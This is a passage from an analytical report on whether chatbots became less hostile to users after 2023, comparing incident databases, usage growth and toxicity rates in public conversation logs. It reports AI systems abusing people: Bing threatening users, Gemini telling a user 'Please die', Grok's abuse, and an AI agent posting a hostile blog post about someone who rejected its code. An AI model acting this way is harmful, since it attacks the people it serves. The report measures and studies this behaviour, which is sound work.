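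Even a complete series would contain very few incidents, so editors' choices would greatly affect the counts. Bing's outbursts might have been a single entry if one editor had processed all the reports on the same day. In Incident 1373, an AI agent published a plainly hostile blog post about a person who had rejected its code. Editors in 2023 had no reason to anticipate such a case because agents were not yet doing this, and a rule designed around chatbots excludes it. If agents work more among people who are not their users, more of their hostility may take this form.

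The chatbot category is also an unreliable guide, because it leaves out the Grok entry, which had the most abusive text in the batch. Atherton put that entry under privacy, identity and reputational harms, presumably because the victim was a politician.

### What MIT's charts add

MIT's tracker should make such searches easier because it sorts incidents into domains of risk and narrower sub-domains, but none of the categories that might include hostile replies is limited to them. A hostile reply could go under "Discrimination and Toxicity", but that domain also covers discrimination, which is a different problem. Tencent described its chatbot's insults as a malfunction, which would fit the sub-domain for systems that lack capability or robustness. The domain for human-computer interaction is another possibility, although according to Booth the growth there includes cases in which a chatbot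 fed someone's delusions.

The most relevant trend in the MIT AI Risk Repository is that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. This does not show that chatbots became better behaved, because the share involving fraud and scams rose every year over the same period, which lowered the combined share of all other incidents. If robustness failures went from 40% of 100 incidents to 20% of 362, for example, their share would halve even though their number rose from 40 to about 72.

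A single year of data can also change the apparent trend. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* page lists false or misleading information among the categories whose share had risen every year since 2022. In January 2026, Booth used the tracker's data to report that AI-generated misinformation and discrimination had both declined in 2025.

The classifications seem fairly good. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers, and MIT's researchers say that their models agree with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But better classification can't correct for which incidents reached the database, and MIT warns that voluntary reporting introduces sampling bias.

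### How the counts go wrong

The biggest problem with using incident counts to answer this question is that one incident can cover any number of hostile replies. Richards and colleagues found that in March 2025 the database contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, an average of about five reports per incident, with a range of 1 to 58. The number of reports doesn't measure the number of victims either, since ten newspapers may describe the same screenshot.

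Grouping is sensible for a catalogue meant to help people avoid repeating mistakes. Paeth and colleagues point out that popular language models have millions of users, so even a rare error can affect thousands of people. Because a separate entry for each case would be impractical, the editors proposed the "variant", an event with the same cause, a similar harm and the same AI system as a known incident. But this makes the number of incidents almost useless as a measure of how often a known fault occurs. Incident 503, for example, would be a single entry however many people Bing had threatened.

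The two databases count Yuanbao's insults differently, possibly because of how they group incidents. The OECD's monitor has separate entries for the insults in January and on Chinese New Year's Eve. Only one of the 257 titles in the AI Incident Database is about Yuanbao, and it covers the January case. The editors may have attached the second case to it as a variant, or nobody may have submitted it.

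The OECD's automatic grouping can also err in the opposite direction. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. A scandal in which the company apologises a week later might therefore count twice. The OECD also switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024 and then began relabelling earlier cases. Figures for 2022 and 2025 are comparable only if the relabelling removed the difference between the two methods.

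The number of entries in a year also depends on how many reports the database takes in. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attributed a dip in 2022 to a reduced intake of reports and cautioned against treating it as a real decline. Growth is often measured from 2022, and the low count that year can inflate the result. Booth reported that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. With 233 incidents in 2024, that rate implies about 104 in 2022. If a normal intake would have produced 150, the true growth was closer to 25% a year.

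In 2026 the editors went looking for cases they had missed. While reading about fake videos in Kosovo's election, Atherton decided to work backward through the local press, and about 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Atherton warned readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur. A few people have this much influence because, as Richards and colleagues found, a handful of submitters have each submitted hundreds of reports, while most have submitted only one. The most active are current or former editors.

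The database's coverage also leans toward English-language media and prominent incidents, according to Stanford HAI. Atherton's searches partly correct this bias. In his May roundup, he described searching news sources in south-eastern Europe and asked readers for more reports in languages other than English. The OECD's monitor is multilingual, so it should have less of this bias.

The monitor can also record hostility that no member of the public received. The OECD entry *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* describes a Lancaster University experiment in which researchers exposed ChatGPT to sustained abuse. The monitor correctly labels it a hazard, since the study reported no harm. But the monitor's total of 18,935 includes hazards, and anyone searching for abusive chatbots would find the experiment among real cases. The AI Incident Database's first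 collection left out academic and hypothetical examples, so more research on hostile chatbots could raise the monitor's count without changing the database's.

Most of these distortions affect the totals more than the few entries about hostile replies. The exception is grouping, which limits how many of those entries there can be. More searching won't raise that low limit unless the editors change how they define an incident.

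### What the press moved on to

If the databases largely record what journalists choose to cover, they can at least show how press coverage has changed. Chen and colleagues used software to group the AI Incident Database's reports by subject. From 2015 to 2018, robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects. Coverage of robots then fell sharply, while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. Reports related to ChatGPT increased greatly in 2023, and the increase spread to reports about other language models and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people).

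The editors' own blog posts changed in a similar way. The AI Incident Database's blog index lists two posts about chatbots in March 2023, one on ChatGPT incidents and one that started from Roose's conversation with Bing. In January 2024, the editors published a survey of deepfakes and child safety.

Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined, according to Booth. Reports of people using AI maliciously, particularly for scams and disinformation, grew eightfold from 2022. Chatbots also remained in the news. The 20 entries in Atherton's chatbot groups from February to July 2026 include suicides, a fatal overdose, a school stabbing and several cases in which a chatbot allegedly reinforced delusions. Only the Yuanbao entry is about an assistant insulting its user.

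The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports from the organization's own data into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage was increasing for some, intermittent for others and declining for the rest. Its summary mentions synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Because the study measures shares, a theme can decline while the number of stories about it rises. Total incidents are about three and a half times their 2022 level, so a theme could lose two thirds of its share and still have slightly more stories than before.

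That makes it hard to say that the press lost interest in hostile chatbots in absolute terms. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents came partly from greater media scrutiny of AI. More reporters are probably looking for chatbot failures now than in February 2023. But they also have more serious failures to write about, and an editor with room for one chatbot story will choose one about a death over one about an insulting reply.

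### Whether a hostile reply still makes news

There are two plausible accounts of how Bing changed later coverage, and they have opposite implications for the trend.

Hostile replies may have become less newsworthy through repetition. In 2023, a search engine that argued with people was astonishing. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) appeared only a week after Microsoft's announcement. After several such stories, readers know that chatbots sometimes say horrible things, so another screenshot attracts less attention. If so, the count of viral cases would exaggerate any improvement.

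The second possibility is that journalists learned from Bing what to look for, and milder cases became worth reporting because they fitted a known story. When Copilot told a user that it didn't care whether they lived or died, Fortune (2024) compared the reply to Microsoft's trouble with Bing a year earlier. If this explanation is right, the count of reported incidents would hide an improvement in how chatbots behave.

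The two accounts imply different trends in severity. If newspapers had grown tired of hostile chatbots, a reply would have to be worse each year to get into print, whereas if they were primed, the stories should include milder and milder replies. Gemini's "Please die" in November 2024 was about as severe as a single message can be. But by August 2025 a chatbot could make news by insulting itself, and in early 2026 by telling a user to "get lost" or by reminiscing about its mother. The press seems to have become more willing to report mild cases, which favours priming.

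The stories could have become milder without any change in journalists' standards, because if training had eliminated the worst replies, only mild ones would be left to report. Reporters may also have chosen the mild stories because each was new in some way. Yuanbao was a Chinese assistant from a famous company that publicly apologised, and Gemini's self-loathing was funny. A fifth user whom Gemini called garbage would have offered nothing new. That may be why the complaint about typed dots in April 2026 never became a bigger story, although the lack of confirmation from Google would be enough to explain it.

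The history of robot stories doesn't settle the matter either. Chen and colleagues interpreted the decline in these stories after 2018 as a shift in journalistic focus, which would be a precedent for the press dropping an AI subject. But their data consisted of press reports, and they had no independent count of robot accidents, so a drop in accidents could also explain the decline.

Most likely both effects are real but apply to different cases. Bing probably made coverage more likely for a hostile reply that came from a new product or had an unusual twist, and less likely for an ordinary insult from a familiar assistant. Ordinary insults matter most for a rate because they are presumably much more common.

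Prolonged, widespread hostility of the kind Bing displayed very probably did become rarer after 2023. The press reported even a "get lost" translated from Chinese, so it would hardly have ignored a major American assistant that threatened its users by name for two weeks. Nothing like that appears in the coverage after 2023, apart from Grok's much shorter episode in July 2025, which was mostly aimed at people other than its users. The argument doesn't extend to isolated replies. Users may have stopped sharing rude replies while journalists were still interested in them, and neither the press nor the databases would have a record of replies that nobody shared.

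## How growth in use changes the count

When Bing's chatbot began insulting people in February 2023, about a million people were testing it. By late 2026, more than a billion people a week were using ChatGPT alone. If hostile replies had stayed as common per conversation, this growth should have produced far more of them, and probably more viral cases. How many more depends on how use is measured, and the figures companies publish are hard to compare.

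### Users per week and per month

OpenAI counts weekly ChatGPT users and releases the number at irregular intervals. Fortune (2024), Search Engine Journal and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* each recorded some of the values below. Google counts monthly users of its Gemini app and updates the total on earnings calls, as in Pichai's (2026) *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Rijo (2026) compiled the quarterly figures in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

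*ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, an October 2026 comparison by The News in Data, also includes Meta AI, whose user total Meta has not updated since May 2025. The comparison leaves out Copilot, the successor to Bing's chatbot.

Grok's figure comes from the *S-1/A*, a stock market filing by its owner, SpaceX. The filing defines a monthly user as someone with a registered account who used Grok or X at least once in 30 days. SpaceX reported about 550 million monthly users across the two services, of whom 117 million used Grok's AI features. Social Media Today concluded that about 21% of X users use Grok, but this is only approximate because the 550 million includes people who use Grok without X.

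| Date | Assistant | Users | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Bing's chatbot | About 1 million | Testers so far | Microsoft |
| Late 2023 | ChatGPT | 100 million | Week | The News in Data |
| Oct 2024 | ChatGPT | 250 million | Week | Fortune |
| Mar 2025 | ChatGPT | 500 million | Week | Search Engine Journal |
| May 2025 | Meta AI | 1 billion | Month | The News in Data |
| Summer 2025 | ChatGPT | 700 million | Week | Search Engine Journal |
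| Third quarter 2025 | Gemini | 650 million | Month | Rijo |
| Feb 2026 | ChatGPT | 900 million | Week | DoNews |
| Mar 2026 | Grok | 117 million | Month | SpaceX |
| Jul 2026 | Gemini | 950 million | Month | Pichai |
| Aug 2026 | ChatGPT | 1 billion | Week | The News in Data |
| Oct 2026 | Gemini | Over 1 billion | Month | Rijo |
| Dec 2026 | ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion | Week | DoNews |

Weekly and monthly figures are easy to mix up. According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), the market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had a billion monthly app users by June 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported the company's announcement at the end of July, but the headline leaves out whether the figure is weekly or monthly. The weekly count passed a billion only in August.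 Comparing June's billion monthly users with February's 900 million weekly users gives growth of 11%, but part of that comes from switching from weekly to monthly figures.

Companies' own user counts can also be higher than outside estimates. In May 2026, Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million.

Monthly totals can also understate growth, because they count a daily user and a one-time visitor equally. Google's monthly users slightly more than doubled to 900 million, from an earlier figure of 400 million quoted in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Pichai said in July that daily users had tripled in a year.

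### Messages

A chatbot can only be hostile when someone writes to it, so the number of messages measures exposure better than the number of users. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT handled about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and over 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many. Weekly users only quadrupled over about the same period, according to Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT. That works out to an increase from about 18 to about 26 messages a week for the average weekly user. Much of the growth came late. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT now handles 2.5 billion prompts a day* put the daily total at about 1 billion seven months earlier.

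UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* converts the mid-2025 total of 2.5 billion messages a day to roughly 29,000 a second. If one reply in 100 million were hostile, ChatGPT would produce 25 a day, or about 9,000 a year. None of the viral episodes from 2024 to 2026 involved ChatGPT, so either its rate is below one in 100 million or nearly all its hostile replies go unreported.

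Use has probably grown a lot since then. Adam Fry of OpenAI said that ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached about a fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). Google put its average at 14 billion searches a day in March 2025. If that is still about right, a fifth would be 2.8 billion a day, more than all the messages people sent ChatGPT each day in mid-2025.

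### The same count at different levels of use

Suppose, for illustration, that one year had three viral cases and a later year had one. To see whether this is evidence of a decline, we can calculate how often chance alone would put at most one of the four cases in the later year if nothing had changed.

With equal use, each of the four cases is equally likely to fall in either year. Of the 16 equally likely arrangements, one puts no cases in the later year and four put exactly one there. The chance of at most one case in the later year is 5/16, or about 31%, so the counts are very weak evidence of a decline.

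Now suppose that the later year had eight times the use. At an unchanged rate, each case has an 8/9 chance of falling in the later year and a 1/9 chance of falling in the earlier one:

- No cases in the later year: (1/9)⁴ = 1/6561
- Exactly one case in the later year: 4 × (8/9) × (1/9)³ = 32/6561

The total is 33/6561, or about 0.5%, so the same counts that gave almost no evidence before are now fairly strong evidence that something changed. If use grew by a factor of r, the total is (1 + 4r) ÷ (1 + r)⁴.

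| Growth in use | Chance of a split this favourable if nothing changed |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| 2 times | 11% |
| 3 times | 5% |
| 4 times | 2.7% |
| 8 times | 0.5% |

Even in the last row, the size of the fall is very uncertain. The simplest estimate is that the later rate is 1/24 of the earlier one, since there were a third as many cases in eight times the use. But the 95% confidence interval runs from less than a thousandth of the earlier rate to about half of it.

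### Publicity and shared causes

The calculation assumes that a hostile reply was equally likely to become news in both years. If that chance fell to an eighth of its earlier level, the drop would exactly cancel the growth in use, and the probability would return to 31%. The chance could conceivably have changed that much in either direction.

Products also differ in how public their replies are. Grok had roughly an eighth as many monthly users as Gemini in spring 2026, by the companies' own figures, yet each accounts for two of the viral episodes since 2024. Grok may be more hostile per message, but its replies on X are also public, whereas Gemini conversations stay private unless users share them. If people move between private and public assistants, the number of viral cases can change even if the models' behavior does not.

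The example also treats the four cases as independent, but viral cases often aren't. One fault can produce several cases, as may have happened with Yuanbao's two insults. One case can also lead to others, because people copy a prompt that worked, as they did with Copilot's SupremacyAGI persona.

If all three of the earlier cases came from a single fault, the comparison is between one episode in each year. With eight times the use in the later year and an unchanged rate, the chance that at most one of the two episodes falls in that year is 17/81, or 21%. Most of the evidence for a decline then disappears, although the number of newspaper stories is the same.

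### What people use assistants for

The third assumption is that messages in the later year gave chatbots as much occasion for hostility as messages in the earlier one. A long conversation about the user's marriage, or about the chatbot's own feelings, gives much more occasion for it than a quick request for a train time. If total use grew eightfold but long personal conversations only doubled, the relevant row of the table may be the second, at 11%, rather than the last.

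*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the mix of uses. The study used an automated system that protected users' privacy to classify a sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product. OpenAI, whose economists took part, says the sample contained 1.5 million conversations. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of use to more than 70%, but this doesn't necessarily mean more personal talk. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations, and self-expression was a relatively small share. Even a small share can be a large number, since 1% of 2.5 billion daily messages is 25 million.

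The Decoder's *ChatGPT search hits a billion weekly queries* reported that OpenAI called search one of ChatGPT's fastest-growing features. If short factual questions make up a larger share of messages than in 2023, hostile replies per message would fall even if no model had improved.

Coding sessions should also be less likely to produce hostile replies than personal conversations, because the subject is impersonal, though the Yuanbao and Gemini coding episodes suggest exceptions.

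Different chatbots attract different kinds of use. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared through public links. ChatGPT conversations averaged 5.28 turns and Gemini's 4.92, against 1.41 for Perplexity, an AI search service. About 63% of requests to Perplexity sought information, compared with 34% for ChatGPT. People may prefer to share their longer or more interesting conversations, so these averages may not hold for ordinary use, but the gap between the search tool and the general assistants is large. Yan and colleagues also found that within every product, conversations with more toxic user messages tended to have more toxic replies, so an influx of ruder users could by itself raise the rate of hostile replies.

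Product design also affects exposure. A product with a looser limit than Bing's original five turns allows more long conversations. Several assistants can now draw on earlier conversations, so a new chat may take on the tone of an earlier argument even though a count of its turns would classify it as short.

Finally, users have moved between assistants. Fortune (2026), citing the analytics firm Apptopia, reported that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Rijo cites figures from the measurement firm Comscore in which ChatGPT's share of US prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026.

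A shift in how messages are divided among assistants can change the average rate of hostile replies even if every assistant stays the same. Suppose that ChatGPT produced one hostile reply per billion messages and its rivals produced three. If ChatGPT received 70% of messages, the average would be 1.6 per billion. If its share fell to 50%, the average would rise by a quarter, to 2.0.

### Back to the real counts

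If five of Bing's first million testers had hostile conversations that became public, which is one way to read Microsoft's "handful", the same rate among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would produce 6,000 public cases. Even if a hostile conversation were now only a hundredth as likely to become public, there would still be 60. Today's leading assistant is therefore almost certainly far less hostile per user than Bing was at its launch, although Bing was an outlier even then.

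It is harder to tell whether mainstream assistants in general improved. By the strictest rule, 2023 had one episode, if all of Bing's outbursts count as one, and 2026 had two, both from Yuanbao. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about twelvefold between late 2023 and late 2026. If use of all assistants grew as much, the simplest estimate is that the rate per user fell to a sixth of its earlier level. But if the rate had not changed, the chance of seeing no more than two of the three episodes in 2026 would be 1 − (12/13)³, or about 21%. A steady or slightly rising count is therefore compatible with a large fall in the rate, but doesn't prove one.

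## Toxicity rates in public conversation logs and user posts

Most hostile replies go unreported, so news stories and incident databases miss them. Logs of real conversations should catch some of them. Several research groups have published such logs, the largest with millions of conversations. That is too much to read, so they use a toxicity classifier. This program scores each message for insults, threats, sexual content and similar categories, and flags any message whose score passes a threshold. Two classifiers appear repeatedly in this work: OpenAI's Moderation API, and Detoxify, a free model trained on online comments.

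Hostile replies could have become rarer after 2023 without a fall in the share of flagged replies, because the users, the products and the classifier all changed.

### WildChat's monthly trend

WildChat is the only one of these logs with a published month-by-month trend, and its share of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its model on 27 June 2023. Its creators collected 1 million conversations, containing more than 2.5 million turns, by offering free access to OpenAI's chat models in exchange for permission to record the conversations anonymously. Yan and colleagues, who compared WildChat with other logs, reported that OpenAI's classifier flagged 5.18% of the chatbot's turns and 6.05% of the users' turns as toxic.

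The timing is decent evidence that the update made the model's output less toxic, because users' habits usually change gradually, whereas a new model reaches everyone on a service at about the same time. Bing's hostile replies in February 2023 may have inflated the starting level for viral cases, but they can't have done so for this trend, because WildChat recorded only OpenAI's models.

But sexual content made up 88.51% of the flagged user turns. The share among flagged replies was probably similar, since a chatbot that accepts a request for erotica replies with sexual content. If it was the same, only about 0.6% of all replies were flagged for anything else, including violent fiction, racist jokes, talk of self-harm and any insults to the user.

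The total could therefore fall a long way without any change in hostility. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of replies in one month, 4.4% for sexual content and 0.6% for everything else. A new model that refuses half of the erotic requests would bring the total down to 2.8%, even if it insulted users as often as the old one did. A change in hostility could also barely affect the total. If 1% of the flagged replies were hostile to the user, doubling the number of hostile replies would raise the total from 5% to 5.05%.

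Within days of the update, WildChat's GPT-4 service also went offline, from July to October 2023, which left users with the older GPT-3.5. This could have lowered the overall toxicity rate without any improvement in either model. For example, if GPT-4 had supplied a quarter of the replies and 11% of them were toxic, against 3% for GPT-3.5, the overall rate would have dropped from 5% to 3% when GPT-4 went offline. These rates are invented, and the real difference between the models may have been small, but a monthly chart of all replies can't separate the effects of the update and the suspension. Some of the people who had come for free access to GPT-4 presumably left as well, so the logs would no longer include their requests.

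Even taken at face value, a single drop in mid-2023 shows the effect of only one update, so it can't establish whether replies kept improving from 2024 to 2026.

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025, but the version that Yan and colleagues list probably doesn't help fill that gap. It has 3,199,860 conversations, about two thirds of 4.8 million, and the missing third probably consists of conversations that a classifier flagged. Public logs often leave out toxic text, and *sharetrawl*, a newer log, was set up partly for that reason and gives WildChat as an example. If so, the smaller version would show almost no toxicity in any month.

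If that explanation is right, about a third of the conversations in the larger release contained something toxic. A conversation counts as toxic if any message in it does, whether the user or the chatbot wrote it, so a rate per conversation is normally much higher than a rate per reply. The difference from 5.18% therefore doesn't show that toxicity rose sharply. Researchers can replay WildChat's prompts with newer models, but its published trend doesn't show whether hostile replies became rarer.

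### The same months with 25 models

From April to August 2023, a website run by academic researchers let anyone chat with language models, either one at a time or two side by side, for free and without registering. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a million of these conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, involving 25 models and about 210,000 internet addresses. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that had little safety training and was one of the site's defaults.

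OpenAI's classifier flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, or about 5%. Sexual content appeared in 62% of the flagged conversations and harassment in 39%, with some overlap. The percentages below are calculated from Zheng and colleagues' counts of flagged conversations for several models.

| Model | Conversations with a flagged user message | With a flagged reply | With a reply flagged for harassment |
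|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 22.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.2% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Claude-2 | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The table somewhat supports the idea that safety training reduces toxic output. Users sent toxic messages to Llama-2-13B-chat, which had a lot of safety training, about as often as to Vicuna-13B, but the share of conversations with flagged replies was 15 times as high for Vicuna-13B. In a fairer comparison, several models received the same 50 jailbreak conversations. The classifier flagged replies in 16% of them for Llama-2 and 18% for Claude-2, compared with 34% for both OpenAI models, 66% for a later version of Vicuna-13B and 74% for Alpaca.

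The decline was in toxic text that users had tried to get from these models, such as cruel jokes. Insulting someone who asked for help with homework is a different behavior, although training that discourages one may well discourage the other.

The two Vicuna models show how much the rate of flagged replies depends on users. Both models came from the same developers, but the share of conversations with flagged replies was eight times as high for the larger one. It also received flagged messages about seven times as often, so most of the difference probably comes from people choosing it for erotica. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, found the same pattern in the log's English conversations. The share of users' opening messages flagged for harassment ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% depending on the model. After the model had replied,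 the range narrowed to between 0.34% and 2.26%. They concluded that most of the variation came from which users each model attracted.

Flagged replies appeared in similar shares of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 conversations on this site, 1.5% and 1.2% respectively. If the two models' rates were also similar on WildChat, the suspension of GPT-4 can't explain much of the fall there, and the update is the more likely cause. That makes WildChat's trend somewhat better evidence that toxic replies became rarer, but no better as evidence about hostile ones.

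### Toxicity by product in ShareChat

ShareChat is closer to ordinary use of mainstream assistants because its conversations come from the companies' own products. The 142,808 conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025, and Yan and colleagues found the links to them in internet archives. OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.2% of the assistants' turns, and Detoxify flagged 1.6%.

| Product | Period of the conversations | Replies flagged by OpenAI's classifier | Replies flagged by Detoxify |
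|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Dec 2024 to Oct 2025 | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini | Apr 2024 to Sep 2025 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude | Not available | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| ChatGPT | May 2023 to Aug 2025 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Perplexity | Apr 2023 to Oct 2025 | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Grok's high rate fits its reputation and its part in the viral cases. But Claude ranks first by one classifier and third by the other, so the order deserves little weight. With only 946 Claude conversations, a few long ones could have a large effect. Claude conversations scored more than twice as high for obscenity as those of any other product, but slightly lower for threats than Grok's and Gemini's. This pattern looks more like explicit fiction or swearing than aggression.

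The average scores across all products show a similar pattern. Assistants' messages scored higher than users' messages for obscenity (0.0136 against 0.0113), lower for insults (0.0079 against 0.0108), and about a third as high for threats (0.0006 against 0.0019). Chatbots that write explicit scenes on request but rarely threaten anyone would produce roughly these scores.

Users' toxicity and assistants' toxicity were fairly strongly correlated in every product. With every classifier Yan and colleagues used, the rank correlation between the two sides' average scores was between 0.45 and 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. They interpreted this as toxic users eliciting toxic replies.

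That interpretation is plausible, and Microsoft described the same tendency in Bing. But a shared subject would also produce the correlation. When a user and an assistant write a violent story together, both sides' messages score high for toxicity although neither is hostile to the other, and a conversation about someone's abusive boss will contain offensive language from both. The assistant could also become hostile first and the user respond with hostility.

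People chose to share these conversations, and it is unclear in which direction that biases the results. Yan and colleagues think users mostly shared conversations they considered appropriate or valuable, which would explain why ShareChat is less toxic than WildChat. The maintainer of sharetrawl, which includes ShareChat's data, warns that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". Both could be true, but of different content. Someone who asked for erotica would usually keep it private, whereas someone whose chatbot told them to die might well share the link because people wanted to see proof. Shared logs could therefore contain less toxic text overall than ordinary use does, but more hostile replies.

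### Why 5.18%, 4.12% and 3.2% are not a trend

The toxicity rates in the three logs don't establish a decline over time, because the logs overlap and ranking them by rate doesn't put them in chronological order. OpenAI's classifier flagged 5.18% of replies in WildChat, 4.12% in LMSYS-Chat-1M when WildChat's creators ran it on that log, and 3.2% in ShareChat. ShareChat has the most recent conversations, but all three logs include the summer of 2023, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has the middle rate, ended in August of that year.

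The logs also cover different models, with OpenAI's in WildChat, mostly Vicuna in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and five commercial products in ShareChat. On the LMSYS website alone, rates ranged from 0.2% to 21.6% of conversations depending on the model, so different models could easily produce a gap of two percentage points between logs.

The users differ at least as much. In WildChat's later release, users' messages averaged nearly 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), about 15 times the average in ShareChat. People evidently pasted long documents or ready-made instructions into WildChat's free service. The service may also have attracted people who wanted something the official app refused or charged for. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a site where people tested models and tried to break them, while ShareChat contains conversations that people were willing to share publicly.

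A crude way to allow for this is to divide the rate for replies by the rate for users' messages:

| Log | Flagged user messages | Flagged replies | Replies ÷ user messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% | 0.86 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% | 1.34 |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% | 1.10 |

By this ratio, chatbots behaved best in WildChat and worst in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the decline disappears. The ratio is too rough to rank the logs reliably, because a polite request can lead to an explicit reply, but it does show that the apparent decline depends on ignoring what users wrote.

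Classifiers also change over time. OpenAI released a new version of its moderation model on 25 August 2023. Zheng and colleagues tested it on a small set of messages, mostly toxic ones that the previous version had missed. It caught some of them but still did much worse than GPT-4. The same log could therefore look more toxic when labelled with the newer version. ShareChat came two years later, and its labels may come from yet another version.

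Finally, toxicity rates are comparable only if they use the same unit. In ShareChat, OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.2% of replies, but 5.8% of conversations contained at least one flagged reply. Comparing the 5.8% with WildChat's 5.18%, which is a share of replies, would make assistants appear to have become more toxic.

### The log that could show a yearly trend

The best available log for this question is sharetrawl, whose maintainer updates it weekly and had collected 244,484 publicly shared conversations by 9 September 2026. They come from nine products, including ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude, and about 31% of the links came from ShareChat's list. The numbers by year are large enough for comparisons:

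| Year | Conversations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 |
| 2023 | 16,604 |
| 2024 | 27,769 |
| 2025 | 85,604 |
| 2026, to September | 104,778 |

One language model screened the conversations, and a stronger one scored and categorized those that might be harmful. The stronger model flagged 14,998 conversations, or 6.15% of the log. Misinformation was the most common category and applied to 84% of the flagged conversations. The label for hate and harassment covers 2,424 conversations, and two similar labels cover 271. Together, these three labels cover at most about 1.1% of the log, or less if some conversations carry more than one of them.

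The maintainer has published flag rates by product and by source, but not by year. Researchers who obtain access could calculate yearly rates, since most of the conversations are dated and nearly all have been scored. They would need a separate rate for each product. Grok accounts for a third of the scored conversations and 55% of the flagged ones, and its flag rate is 10.37%, compared with 4.13% for ChatGPT. Without Grok, the overall rate drops from 6.15% to 4.08%. Because Grok barely appears before late 2024, the combined yearly rate would probably rise even if each product's rate had stayed the same.

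Some dates would also need checking. Each conversation's year comes from the date it took place or the date the maintainer captured it, whichever is earlier. If the original date is missing, a conversation from 2024 that entered the log in 2026 counts as a 2026 conversation. Nearly 10,000 conversations have no date.

The harassment labels apply to whole conversations, so the harassing text may be the user's. Labeling each message separately would help, but the measured rate would then depend heavily on the classifier. Detoxify flagged 1.69% of nearly 2 million messages, while Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 4.80% of the same number. To compare years, a researcher would therefore have to use the same classifier and threshold for all of them.

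This filtering leaves few conversations. If 1.1% of the 2023 conversations had a harassment label, that would be about 180, and only a minority of those would contain a hostile reply from a mainstream assistant. That might be enough to detect an 80% fall, but not a 20% fall. Someone could read all 180, though, which would be more informative than running another classifier.

### What users post and complain about

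Another kind of evidence is the chatbot replies that users post publicly and the reviews they write of the chatbots. Most published studies of this evidence cover companion apps or social bots, not mainstream assistants.

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, collected screenshots that people posted from January 2022 to December 2023 in Reddit forums about companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai. They extracted more than 30,000 dialogues with a model that reads images, then scored each turn with OpenAI's classifier. In 26.78% of the dialogues, at least one turn scored above 0.5 for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm.

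Monthly rates of sexual and violent language from users rose sharply from early 2023, harassment followed soon after, and the chatbots' extreme language increased in parallel. WildChat showed the opposite trend that year. Both trends could be accurate, since OpenAI was tightening its models while companion apps were attracting people who wanted fewer limits.

The rise may also reflect changes in who was posting. In late 2022, just before the rates went up, activity surged in newer forums, such as the one for Character.AI, while the older Replika forum stayed stable. Chu and colleagues grouped the comments under posts with harmful chatbot replies by theme, and humour and entertainment was the most common. If more people posted screenshots to amuse each other, the share of extreme dialogues would rise even if the apps hadn't changed.

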